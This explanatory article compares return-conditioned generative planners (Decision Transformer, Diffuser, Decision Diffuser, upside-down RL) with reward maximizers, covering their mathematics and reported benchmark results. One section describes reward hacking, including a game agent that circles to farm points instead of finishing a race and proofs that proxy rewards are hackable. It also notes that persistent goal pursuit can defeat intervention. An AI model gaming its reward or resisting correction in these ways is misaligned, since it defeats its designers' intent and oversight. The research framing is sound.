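# Do Return-Conditioned Generative Planners Pursue Goals Differently from Reward Maximizers?

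## What does it mean to condition on a reward instead of maximizing it?

A return-conditioned generative planner is a machine-learning model that learns what recorded behaviour looks like, along with the score each record earned. When a user requests a score, it produces the behaviour that would accompany that score. A reward maximizer, the more familiar alternative, is a system whose training or search keeps changing its behaviour to raise the score. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and researchers have tried both on much the same tasks, mostly video games and simulated robots. The two reach a high score in different ways, which may matter when the score is a poor measure of what the user wanted.

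### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes an agent, the decision-maker, acting in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that picks the actions; π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, or from a given step t to its end at step T:

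R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a walker on a network of points receives a reward of −1 for every step that starts away from a goal point, and 0 once it is there. A four-step route to the goal has a return of −4 and a seven-step route has a return of −7, so the shortest route has the highest return.

Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours finishing early. Return-conditioned methods can add up the raw rewards without discounting.

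The same overview discusses the "reward hypothesis", the claim that anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such a number. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Conditioning on a reward sets a goal without assuming that pursuing it means maximizing reward.

### How a maximizer learns

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), which is the return averaged over randomness in both the environment and the policy. There are two main ways to raise J(π).

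Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, usually by changing the parameters of a neural network. The agent plays a batch of games, and the algorithm makes actions followed by better-than-usual returns more probable and actions followed by worse returns less probable. Then the agent plays again with the new policy. Each round is a small step toward higher J. The steps are noisy because a good move can occur in an unlucky game, so many versions learn an estimate of the usual return to compare against.

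Action-value methods learn a table or network Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. For the best possible policy these values obey the equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

in which s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the environment might go. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing to do afterwards. Q-learning, the standard method of this type, starts from poor estimates. After every observed step it moves Q(s, a) a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. To act, the agent takes whichever action has the highest Q.

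In its basic form, neither method has a mechanism for keeping behaviour close to what people or earlier programs did in the same situation. If a bizarre sequence of moves comes up and scores better, training shifts behaviour towards it.

### Learning from a log

So far the agent has been free to try actions and see what happens, which is online learning. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed log of past trajectories and cannot collect more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives three examples: a hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, a central bank cannot experiment with interest rates, and a firm with ten years of transaction records may want better prices without running trials. The behaviour policy, π₀, is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log.

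Maximizers can learn offline, but they need safeguards against overestimated values. A learned Q estimates a value for every action, including actions that don't appear in the log. If one of those estimates is too high, the learner can't correct it by trying the action, and taking the maximum tends to select the overestimated actions. The usual remedies either lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the new policy close to π₀.

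Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the logged action in each state, without maximizing reward or estimating value. It copies bad actions as accurately as good ones. Return conditioning uses the same training method but adds one input, the return that followed the action.

### A log of 100 games

Suppose a log holds 100 rounds of a short game, 5 of which ended in a high score. The player went left first in 80 rounds, and 3 of those ended in a high score. In the other 20, the player went right first, and 2 did.

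A maximizer chooses the opening that most often leads to a high score. Going right did so in 2 of 20 games (10%) and going left in 3 of 80 (3.75%), so the maximizer always goes right. A model conditioned on a high score considers only the five high-scoring games and reproduces their openings in the same proportions, so it goes left with probability 3/5 and right with probability 2/5. It chooses the better opening more often than the players in the log, who went right in only a fifth of games, but far less often than the maximizer, because its choice still depends on how often the players chose each opening.

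Five high scores are little evidence, so an online maximizer would play more games to improve its estimates, and it might try an opening that isn't in the log. A model that only counts logged games gives that opening a probability of zero.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write the count as a formula, the "behaviour function":

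B(a, s, d, h) = Nₐ(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

Here N is the number of logged segments of play that begin in state s, last h steps and earn a total reward of d, and Nₐ is the number of those segments whose first action was a. The pair (d, h) is a command to obtain that much reward in that many steps. The paper's toy environment has a start state with two actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1. Action a₂ gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. A command for a return of 2 in one step selects a₁. A command for a return of 1 selects a₂ if the horizon is one step, but a₁ if it is two, since 2 − 1 = 1. Each command specifies an amount of reward instead of telling the agent to maximize it, so in principle a user can request a mediocre result as easily as a good one.

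The name "upside-down" comes from swapping the roles of actions and scores. Q takes an action and outputs an expected score, while B takes a score and outputs probabilities for actions. The swap is not quite symmetrical, because Q is an average over everything that might happen and d is one particular outcome. For example, one action might yield 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always yields 1. Both have an expected return of 1, but only the first ever appears in records with a return of 10.

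Real logs seldom contain an exact match for a given state, return and number of steps, so in practice a neural network replaces the count. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training the network to predict the action that achieved a given reward in a given state, then setting the requested reward to the maximum when acting. During play, the program subtracts each reward from the request as it comes in, and the remainder is the return-to-go. The network also produces an action when no record matches the request, whereas the counting formula would divide zero by zero.

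### When the score is wrong

A reward rarely captures everything its designers care about, so the score a system works with is called a proxy reward. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case of a misspecified reward, a boat race in the computer game Coast Runners, and DeepMind (2020) explains what went wrong. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it received reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The trained agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. An account from the Manhattan Institute adds that the agent circled in a sheltered lagoon with three targets, and that players could win without crossing the finish line. The extra reward had changed which policy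 was best, and the learning algorithm correctly found that policy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, the two rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is not hackable here.

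Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random), every pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. A pair counts as hackable if even one change of policy that improves the proxy reward would lower the true reward, whether or not a particular training run would find that change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe a recurring pattern in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

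They use "optimising" to mean a search through candidate policies that tends towards those with more proxy reward. Fitting a model to logged data and then requesting a high return appears to be a different procedure.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Diffuser

This line of work begins with Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), which proposed that an agent should take rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. The aim was to turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Barto and Dietterich had concluded in 2004 that this could not be done in general. The method gets around this obstacle by treating whatever an agent did, in hindsight, as a correct demonstration of how to get the return it got. Srivastava and colleagues built the first working version and state that it does not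 formally maximize expected return. However, their agents learned online by keeping their best games and then targeting returns between the average of those games and somewhat above it. Repeating this process can raise scores over time.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to offline learning in 2021. Their Decision Transformer trains the architecture behind large language models on logged trajectories and takes the requested return as a prompt. In the network-of-points task, the model trained only on random walks but still produced shortest routes when prompted with the highest possible return. On nine simulated locomotion datasets, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading offline maximizer and 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning.

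*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which generates a whole trajectory at once by removing noise from it step by step. A second model, which predicts return, steers the process. Part of the motive was that in ordinary planning, a powerful optimizer searching for the best plan inside a learned model of the world tends to exploit the model's mistakes. The resulting plans look more like inputs designed to fool the model than like good behaviour. Diffuser instead makes planning nearly the same as sampling from the model.

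### Three comparisons

Flawed rewards are one of the oldest difficulties in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize. A weaker proxy might be good enough if a conditioned model uses the reward only to select among things people have already done. But users also want results better than what people have already done, and the ways of getting them, such as stronger steering and repeated rounds of training, may bring back the optimization pressure that conditioning seemed to avoid.

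The most direct comparison is to test for specification gaming by training both kinds of system on the same flawed reward and seeing whether, and how badly, each exploits the flaw. The conditioned model's behavior should depend largely on whether its training data includes examples of the exploit.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system adapts its behaviour to keep bringing about an outcome when circumstances change. If someone blocks the usual route, a strongly goal-directed system finds another. This persistence is useful when the goal is right, but it can also defeat an attempt to intervene when the goal is wrong. It therefore matters whether a model that imitates successful trajectories also learns to recover when one of them fails.

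Both a maximizer and a conditioned model can encounter states that were absent from their training data. Users who want better performance can also ask a conditioned model for a return that no trajectory in its training data reached.

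## How do decision transformers and diffusion planners turn a requested return into actions?

Neural networks can replace the counting formula in upside-down reinforcement learning in several ways. Some networks produce one action at a time and others a whole plan. Some take the desired return as an input, while others instead rely on a second model that predicts a plan's return and pushes the plan towards higher values.

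### The Decision Transformer, step by step

A transformer is a neural network for sequences. The units of the sequence are tokens. To make a prediction, the network takes a weighted mix of the tokens so far, with weights that it computes from the tokens themselves. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words. Chen and colleagues used three tokens for every time step of a trajectory:

R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …, R̂(T), s(T), a(T)

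Here s(t) is the state, a(t) the action and R̂(t) the return-to-go. During training, R̂(t) is the sum of the rewards in the logged trajectory from step t to its end. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of individual rewards because the action should depend on the reward still to come.

Each return, state and action passes through a small layer that turns it into a vector of a common length, and the network adds another vector that marks the time step. The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the robot tasks and 30 for most of the video games. A mask stops each position from using later tokens, so the prediction of a(t) can use R̂(t), s(t) and everything earlier in the window, but not a(t) itself.

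Training compares the predicted action with the logged one. For discrete actions, such as button presses, the loss is

L = − average of log π( a(t) | R̂, s and a from the last K steps, up to s(t) )

and it falls as the network gives the logged action more probability. For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the network outputs a single action and the loss is the mean squared difference from the logged one. Neither loss contains a term that favours high returns. A trajectory that went badly counts as much as one that went well, and from it the network learns which actions go with a low return.

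If the vehicle swerves left around an obstacle in half the matching records and right in the other half, the single action with the smallest average squared error is to drive straight at the obstacle.

To use the trained network, a program runs a loop:

1. The user chooses a target return, and the program places it in front of the starting state.
2. The network outputs an action, and the program carries it out.
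3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, then adds the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence. It drops anything older than K steps.
5. The program goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

Suppose the requested return is 10 and the first two rewards are 3 and 0. Before the third action, the network receives 10, s(1), a(1), 7, s(2), a(2), 7, s(3). It then outputs the action that usually followed such a sequence in the log. The program never compares alternative actions or predicts their outcomes.

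### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on 500,000 steps of Atari play, 1% of what an earlier game-playing program had recorded while it learned. They compared it mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline maximizer that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the training data. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the Decision Transformer beat CQL at Breakout (267.5 to 211.1, though its three training runs varied widely) and came close at Pong (106.1 to 111.9). It scored far below CQL at Qbert (15.4 to 104.2), and both scored very low at Seaquest (2.5 and 1.7).

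The Decision Transformer's advantage over CQL was largest when reward came late. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 trajectories of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Chen and colleagues also moved all the reward in a robot-hopping task to the final step. CQL's score on one dataset dropped from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. The return-to-go at the first step already includes a reward that arrives at the final step, whereas Q-learning has to pass that information back one step at a time.

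Chen and colleagues found that a much cruder method, behaviour cloning on only the best-scoring part of the log, did nearly as well as the Decision Transformer on some of these tasks. In Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful trajectories succeeded 95.1% of the time. On eight robot datasets, cloning the top 10% of the data came within two points of the Decision Transformer on average. On Atari, where data was scarce, the same filter left too little to learn from, and cloning scored 28.5 at Breakout and 2.5 at Pong. The Decision Transformer evidently learned something there from trajectories unlike the ones it was supposed to reproduce.

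The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the robot tasks disappeared in a later comparison. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from the original CQL paper, which used an earlier version of D4RL, the standard collection of logged datasets for offline learning. On the corrected version, Janner and colleagues list average scores over the nine locomotion datasets of 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

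### A small network does about as well

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues found in *RvS* (2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, that the transformer mattered less than the conditioning. They used an ordinary network with two layers of 1,024 units, which took the current state and one description of the outcome as input, with no history. The outcome was either the average reward over the rest of the episode or a goal state that the trajectory later reached. Training maximized the log-probability of the logged action, as before.

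On twelve locomotion datasets, the small network conditioned on reward averaged 54.7, the Decision Transformer averaged 57.0, and cloning the best 10% of trajectories averaged 56.2. CQL, which Emmons and colleagues reran, averaged 63.0. On logs of random actions, CQL scored 10.1, while both return-conditioned methods scored about 4.

History may still matter in Atari games. When Chen and colleagues cut their transformer's context window to one step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that a longer window lets the network identify which of the many policies in the training data produced the preceding actions.

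The choice of outcome mattered much more than the architecture. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze, the small network averaged 25.6 with a requested reward and 53.5 with a goal location. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm must complete several chores, the scores were 1.0 and 54.0. Emmons and colleagues suspect that a location gives the network more information about how to generalize than a single number does. But conditioning on a goal requires knowing what the reward function rewards, which someone working from logged data may not know.

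Emmons and colleagues also checked how closely the achieved return matched the requested one. One of their datasets for a walking robot mixes data from a mediocre policy and an expert one. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105, because the network reproduced one policy or the other rather than anything in between. Chen and colleagues had found a close match for the same robot, but their dataset came from an agent in the middle of learning and contained many levels of skill. The requested return therefore selects among the kinds of behaviour in the dataset. Finding the right value takes trial and error, and Emmons and colleagues tuned it separately for each task.

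### Letting the model choose the return

Tuning the target return is awkward for one task and more so for dozens, because a good score in one game may be impossible in another. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that a person specifies the target return in the original Decision Transformer, while the multi-game version predicts it.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, changed the order of the tokens to make this possible. Each step now runs observation, return-to-go, action, reward, and the network learns to predict the last three. Given a screen, it can therefore estimate how likely each return is, judging by the play in the log. Most of that play is mediocre, so sampling from this estimate would usually request a mediocre result. Lee and colleagues instead sample a return R with log-probability proportional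 to

log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns allowed, and κ, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the formula favours high returns. The network then predicts an action for the sampled return, and the whole procedure repeats at the next step with a fresh return.

For example, with the range of −20 to 100 that Lee and colleagues use for returns, each extra 30 points multiplies a return's weight by exp(10 × 30/120), or about 12. If the network gives returns of 30, 60 and 90 probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula changes them to 26%, 31% and 43% after rescaling. The requested return is usually higher than what the typical player in the log achieved, but a return that the network gives zero probability is never requested. This is reward tilting, which reweights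 a base distribution by the exponential of reward, applied here to the requested return rather than the action.

Chen and colleagues had used a similar method in their network-of-points example. The model generated its own returns, and the program multiplied their probabilities by a factor that favoured short paths. About 16% of the resulting paths combined segments from different random walks in new ways.

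Lee and colleagues trained a single network with 200 million parameters on logs of 41 Atari games, which ranged from beginner to expert play. It averaged 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the play in the logs. Networks that specialized in one game still did better. Lee and colleagues evaluated only one run because training took so long.

### Searching among likely futures

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which was developed at the same time as the Decision Transformer. It predicts everything in the trajectory, including what the environment will do, and uses those predictions to search for a good plan. Unlike the Decision Transformer, it takes no requested return.

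The network works with discrete tokens, so a program first sorts every number into bins. If a robot's state has 10 numbers and its action has 3, one time step takes 14 tokens, including one for the reward. For planning, the sequence also includes the discounted reward-to-go. Training maximizes the log-probability of each token given the earlier ones. The trained model can continue a trajectory from any point, much as a language model continues a sentence.

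Language systems often choose a continuation by beam search. The program keeps a fixed number B of partial sequences, extends each in many ways, retains the B most probable results and repeats. Run on trajectories, this search yields a probable continuation of the logged behaviour, which amounts to imitation over a long horizon. For reward-seeking, Janner, Li and Levine changed the ranking. The model proposes whole transitions (action, reward, next state and reward-to-go) according to their probability, but the program ranks the partial plans by

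predicted rewards so far + predicted reward-to-go

If the beam width is two and three candidates score 6, 5 and 4, the search drops the one that scored 4 and extends the other two. When the search ends, the agent executes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and searches again.

Including reward-to-go in the ranking keeps the search from favouring plans that earn a reward early but little afterward. This estimate is imperfect because it predicts what the behaviour policy would go on to earn, and the planner might earn more. On the hardest tasks with rare rewards, the method needed a value function from ordinary reinforcement learning instead.

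Janner and colleagues' Trajectory Transformer is a maximizer in the sense that it picks the highest-scoring candidate sequence of actions. It draws actions from the same model that predicts states, so most candidates resemble actions in the log, whereas a conventional planner may try any sequence, however unlike the log. On the nine locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, about four points above the Decision Transformer.

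### How a diffusion model generates data

Transformers build a trajectory one token at a time. Diffusion models start with random numbers in every position and refine them all together.

To train one, a program takes an example from the data, x₀, and adds noise to it in small steps:

x(k+1) = √α(k) · x(k) + √(1 − α(k)) · noise

The noise is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and α(k) is a fixed number slightly below 1. Each step shrinks what is left of the example and adds noise, until only noise remains. The index k counts these noise steps, which are separate from the time steps t in a trajectory.

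The program can also jump to any noise level at once, using ᾱ(k), the product of the α values up to that point:

x(k) = √ᾱ(k) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ(k)) · ε

If x₀ is the single number 2, ᾱ is 0.64 and the noise ε is 1, then x(k) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The network receives 2.2 and the noise level k, and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x(k), k)‖², where ε_θ is the network's output. The prediction cannot always be right, because a clean value of 2.75 with no noise would also have given 2.2. The best prediction is an average over the possible noise values, weighted by how common each corresponding clean value is in the data, so the network learns what the data looks like by learning to predict the noise well.

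To generate a sample, the program reverses this process, starting with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh randomness. This repeats until the sample is clean. Each step draws x(k−1) from a bell curve whose mean μ depends on the network's estimate and whose variance is Σ(k).

Guidance relies on the fact that the noise estimate equals ∇ log p(x(k)) up to a negative factor. This gradient is the direction in which a noisy sample would become more probable. Statisticians call it the score, though it has nothing to do with reward. Removing noise moves the sample towards what is common in the data, and a designer can steer the process by adding a second direction.

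### Diffuser: shifting a plan by a gradient

Diffuser treats a trajectory as a table with one column per time step, with states in the upper rows and actions in the lower ones. The network denoises the whole table at once. Janner and colleagues chose this over predicting one step after another because a decision now may depend on where the plan has to end. Each denoising step adjusts a column using only nearby columns, so a single step can make neighbouring moments consistent but not the whole plan. Over many steps, these local corrections spread along the plan and make it coherent. Working locally also lets the model combine parts of different training paths. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two paths where they crossed.

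The diffusion model knows nothing about reward. A second network, J, learns from the same trajectories to predict the return of a noisy plan. Planning then goes as follows. The program observes the current state and fills the table with noise. At each denoising step, it computes the usual mean μ, shifts it in the direction in which J rises fastest, and draws the next version of the plan from

τ(k−1) ~ N( μ + w Σ(k) ∇J(μ), Σ(k) )

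where N(mean, variance) is the bell curve and w is the strength of the guidance. The program then overwrites the first state in the table with the real current state, so that the plan starts where the agent is. Image editors fill in a missing part of a photograph in the same way, by holding the known pixels fixed. When the plan is clean, the agent executes its first action, discards the rest and plans again from the new state. For the locomotion tasks, Diffuser planned 32 steps ahead with 20 rounds of denoising.

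The shift comes from a probabilistic argument in which a label y marks a trajectory as "optimal" with probability equal to the exponential of its return. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a valid probability only if the rewards are zero or negative. Subtracting a constant from the rewards can ensure this. Trajectories that carry the label then follow the distribution p(τ) · exp(return), up to a normalizing constant. The logarithm of the label's probability is the return, so its gradient is ∇J.

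This is a case of classifier guidance, which steers a diffusion model with a separate model p(y | τ) of how well a noisy sample τ fits a label y. The general formula is

guided gradient = ∇ log p(τ) + w ∇ log p(y | τ)

With w = 0, the planner imitates the log and ignores reward. As w grows, the return counts for more relative to the log. Suppose there are two possible plans, a common one with probability 0.9 and return −3, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and return −1. Weighting each plan by p(τ) · exp(w × return) gives the rare plan a probability of 45% when w = 1 and 86% when w = 2. A real planner only approximates this distribution, and Janner and colleagues had to adjust w, using 0.1 for most tasks and 0.0001 for one hopping dataset.

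Because reward enters only through J, the same diffusion model can serve other goals. In a set of maze tasks, Janner and colleagues did not use J. They fixed the first state of the table at the start and the last at the goal, and the model filled in the route. Diffuser averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best of the offline maximizers they tested. When they moved the goal at the start of every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while IQL fell to 16.9 even though they had retrained it to take a goal as input.

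On the nine locomotion datasets, where J supplied the goal, Diffuser averaged 77.5, almost the same as CQL. Janner and colleagues also tried using the diffusion model only as a simulator inside a conventional trajectory optimizer, which did no better than random. Diffuser's performance therefore seems to come from generating and steering the plan in one process rather than from unusually accurate predictions.

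Replanning at every step is slow. A diffusion planner can save time by adding a little noise to its previous plan and denoising it again. On one walking task, this took only a tenth of the denoising steps and slightly reduced performance.

A short plan can also miss rewards that come after it ends. Foffano and colleagues give an example with a three-step planning window, in which one route yields slightly more reward within the window and the other leads to a reward of 10 just beyond it. A guide that adds up the rewards inside the window favours the wrong route. They replace this sum with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state, counting rewards after the window ends.

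### Decision Diffuser: taking the return as an input

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, dropped the separate return model. Their Decision Diffuser rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and gives the return to the diffusion network as an input, as a Decision Transformer does. Training sometimes replaces the return with a blank, written ∅, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a requested return. To request the best behaviour, the user sets the return y to 1.

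Ajay and colleagues found that conditioning alone let too much mediocre behaviour through, because most of the trajectories in the logs were far from optimal. They strengthened the request with classifier-free guidance, which combines the network's two noise predictions:

ε̂ = (1 − w) · ε_θ(τ, ∅) + w · ε_θ(τ, y)

With w = 0 the requested return has no effect, and with w = 1 the model is an ordinary conditional model. Above 1, the formula moves past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from typical ones. For example, if the unconditional prediction for some number in the plan is 0.5 and the conditional one is 0.2, then w = 3 gives (−2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) = −0.4.

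The two kinds of guidance are closely related. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(y | τ) = ∇ log p(τ | y) − ∇ log p(τ)

Substituting the right-hand side into the classifier guidance formula gives (1 − w) ∇ log p(τ) + w ∇ log p(τ | y), which is the classifier-free combination. With perfect models and the same label, the two methods would steer identically. In practice, Diffuser follows the gradient of a network trained to predict return, while Decision Diffuser follows the difference between two predictions of a network trained only to remove noise.

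Decision Diffuser also plans only future states, not actions, because actions such as joint torques change abruptly and are hard to model. A second small network, trained on the same log, predicts which action leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. The agent takes that action and plans again. Decision Diffuser also scales down the random noise added at each denoising step, which keeps samples closer to the most probable plans.

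On the nine locomotion datasets, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8, ahead of both CQL and the Trajectory Transformer. On two kitchen datasets it averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for CQL. It is hard to say how much of this came from the type of guidance. When Ajay and colleagues gave the original Diffuser classifier-free guidance and changed nothing else, its score rose on two hopping datasets and fell on a third, from 96.8 to 76.5. Leaving actions out of the plan raised the score on the third dataset to 100.

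The input can be something other than a return, such as a constraint. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on block-stacking demonstrations, each labeled with one constraint, such as "this block above that one". They then added the guidance terms for several constraints, and the resulting plans satisfied them together about 64% of the time, though no demonstration had shown the combination.

### Where performance stands

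Return-conditioned transformers remain competitive with offline maximizers such as CQL. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the return-to-go from the token sequence and mixed it into the network's representation of the state, arguing that a single number does not need its own token. This shortens the sequence by a third and reduces the transformer's theoretical computation to four-ninths of the original. Their version averaged 82.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 76.2 for the standard Decision Transformer, 80.6 for CQL and 83.3 for the best recent sequence model.

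The differences are larger on six datasets in which a robot hand handles a pen, a hammer or a door. Wang and colleagues report scores of 53.1 for their model, 32.2 for the standard Decision Transformer and 15.6 for CQL. These datasets consist of human demonstrations and copies of them, which suits imitation-based methods. The maximizers in the comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how newer ones would do.

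Guided diffusion is now also used in online learning, where it can work alongside a reward maximizer. In Foffano and colleagues' system, an ordinary reinforcement learner estimates advantages, and the diffusion model uses those estimates to generate high-advantage trajectories for the learner to train on. On four simulated robot tasks, this system outperformed a Diffuser-style reward guide and two standard policy-gradient methods, in some cases by a factor of two.

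### From imitation to search

The table orders the methods by how directly they search for a high predicted return. The order is approximate because guidance strength can move a method up or down. Diffuser with w = 0 only imitates, and Decision Diffuser with a large w departs far from conditional imitation.

| Method | What supplies the goal | How it arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|
| RvS network, Decision Transformer | A return that the user requests (or, for RvS, a goal state) | Predicts the next action directly |
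| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | A return sampled from the model's own predictions, tilted towards high values | Predicts the next action for that return |
| Decision Diffuser | The highest return on the training scale, as an input that w amplifies | Generates future states, then infers the action that leads to the first of them |
| Trajectory Transformer | The model's predictions of reward and reward-to-go | Generates likely continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted total |
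| Diffuser | The gradient of a separate model that predicts return | Shifts the whole plan up the gradient while denoising, then takes its first action |
| Advantage-guided diffusion | The gradient of a reinforcement learner's advantage estimate | Generates high-advantage trajectories on which the learner trains its policy |

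## What does conditioning on success optimize?

Return-conditioned models often outscore most of the play they learned from, although nothing in their training loss favours high returns. The improvement comes from conditioning on success, which makes the model act as the behaviour policy did when it succeeded. This is a form of optimization, but there is a limit on how far the result can move from what the behaviour policy usually did. The rarer success was in the logged data, the looser that limit is, and designers can loosen it further with guidance.

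### The success-conditioned policy

The simplest case has only two outcomes, success and failure. Three quantities describe the behaviour policy π₀:

- π₀(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the probability of eventual success if it takes a in s and then carries on as usual. This is the expected return when success pays 1 and failure pays 0.
- V(s) is the probability of success from s, averaged over the actions π₀ might take there.

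The success-conditioned policy π₊ is the distribution of actions in state s among the runs that later succeeded. Bayes' rule gives

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Conditioning on success multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. In the log of 100 games, going right had a probability of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.10, and the average success rate was 0.05. Its new probability is 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 0.4, which matches the two-fifths from the count.

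Suppose π₀ chooses equally often between two actions, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average V is 0.5, so conditioning on success picks the better action with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 90%. It then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs, compared with 50% for the behaviour policy. A maximizer always picks the better action and succeeds in 90% of runs.

A policy conditioned on success responds to the ratio between actions' success rates, while a maximizer simply picks the action with the highest rate. If two equally common actions succeed 2% and 1% of the time, the conditioned policy chooses the better one twice as often. If they succeed 51% and 50% of the time, it chooses them almost equally often.

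Since Q cannot exceed 1, the formula also implies that conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, no action can more than double in probability, but if it succeeds once in a thousand runs, an action can become up to a thousand times as likely. A quantilizer, which samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution, similarly multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q.

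### A trust region that the data set

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) identifies the optimization problem that π₊ solves as a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods improve a policy in steps, and each step maximizes an estimate of the improvement subject to a limit on how much the policy can change.

The estimate uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much an action raises the chance of success above the average. It adds up the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. The estimate is approximate because the new policy may visit different states.

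For distance, the problem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) · ( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 )²

where the sum runs over actions. The limit on this distance is what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of Q across the behaviour policy's actions divided by V². It is large when the choice of action made a large difference to success. Russo proves that π₊ maximizes the estimated improvement among all policies whose total χ² distance from π₀ is no greater than the total action-influence. Both totals weight each state by how often successful trajectories pass through it.

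The proof starts from Bayes' rule in a slightly different form:

π₊(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 = A(s, a) / V(s)

The left side is the proportional change in an action's probability, and the right side is the action's relative advantage. Any policy's estimated improvement is, up to a constant, the average of the product of these two quantities, which works like a dot product of two vectors. If the first vector's length is limited, the dot product is largest when that vector points the same way as the second and is as long as the limit allows. Conditioning makes the two vectors identical, so it changes the policy in the best direction and by the full amount allowed.

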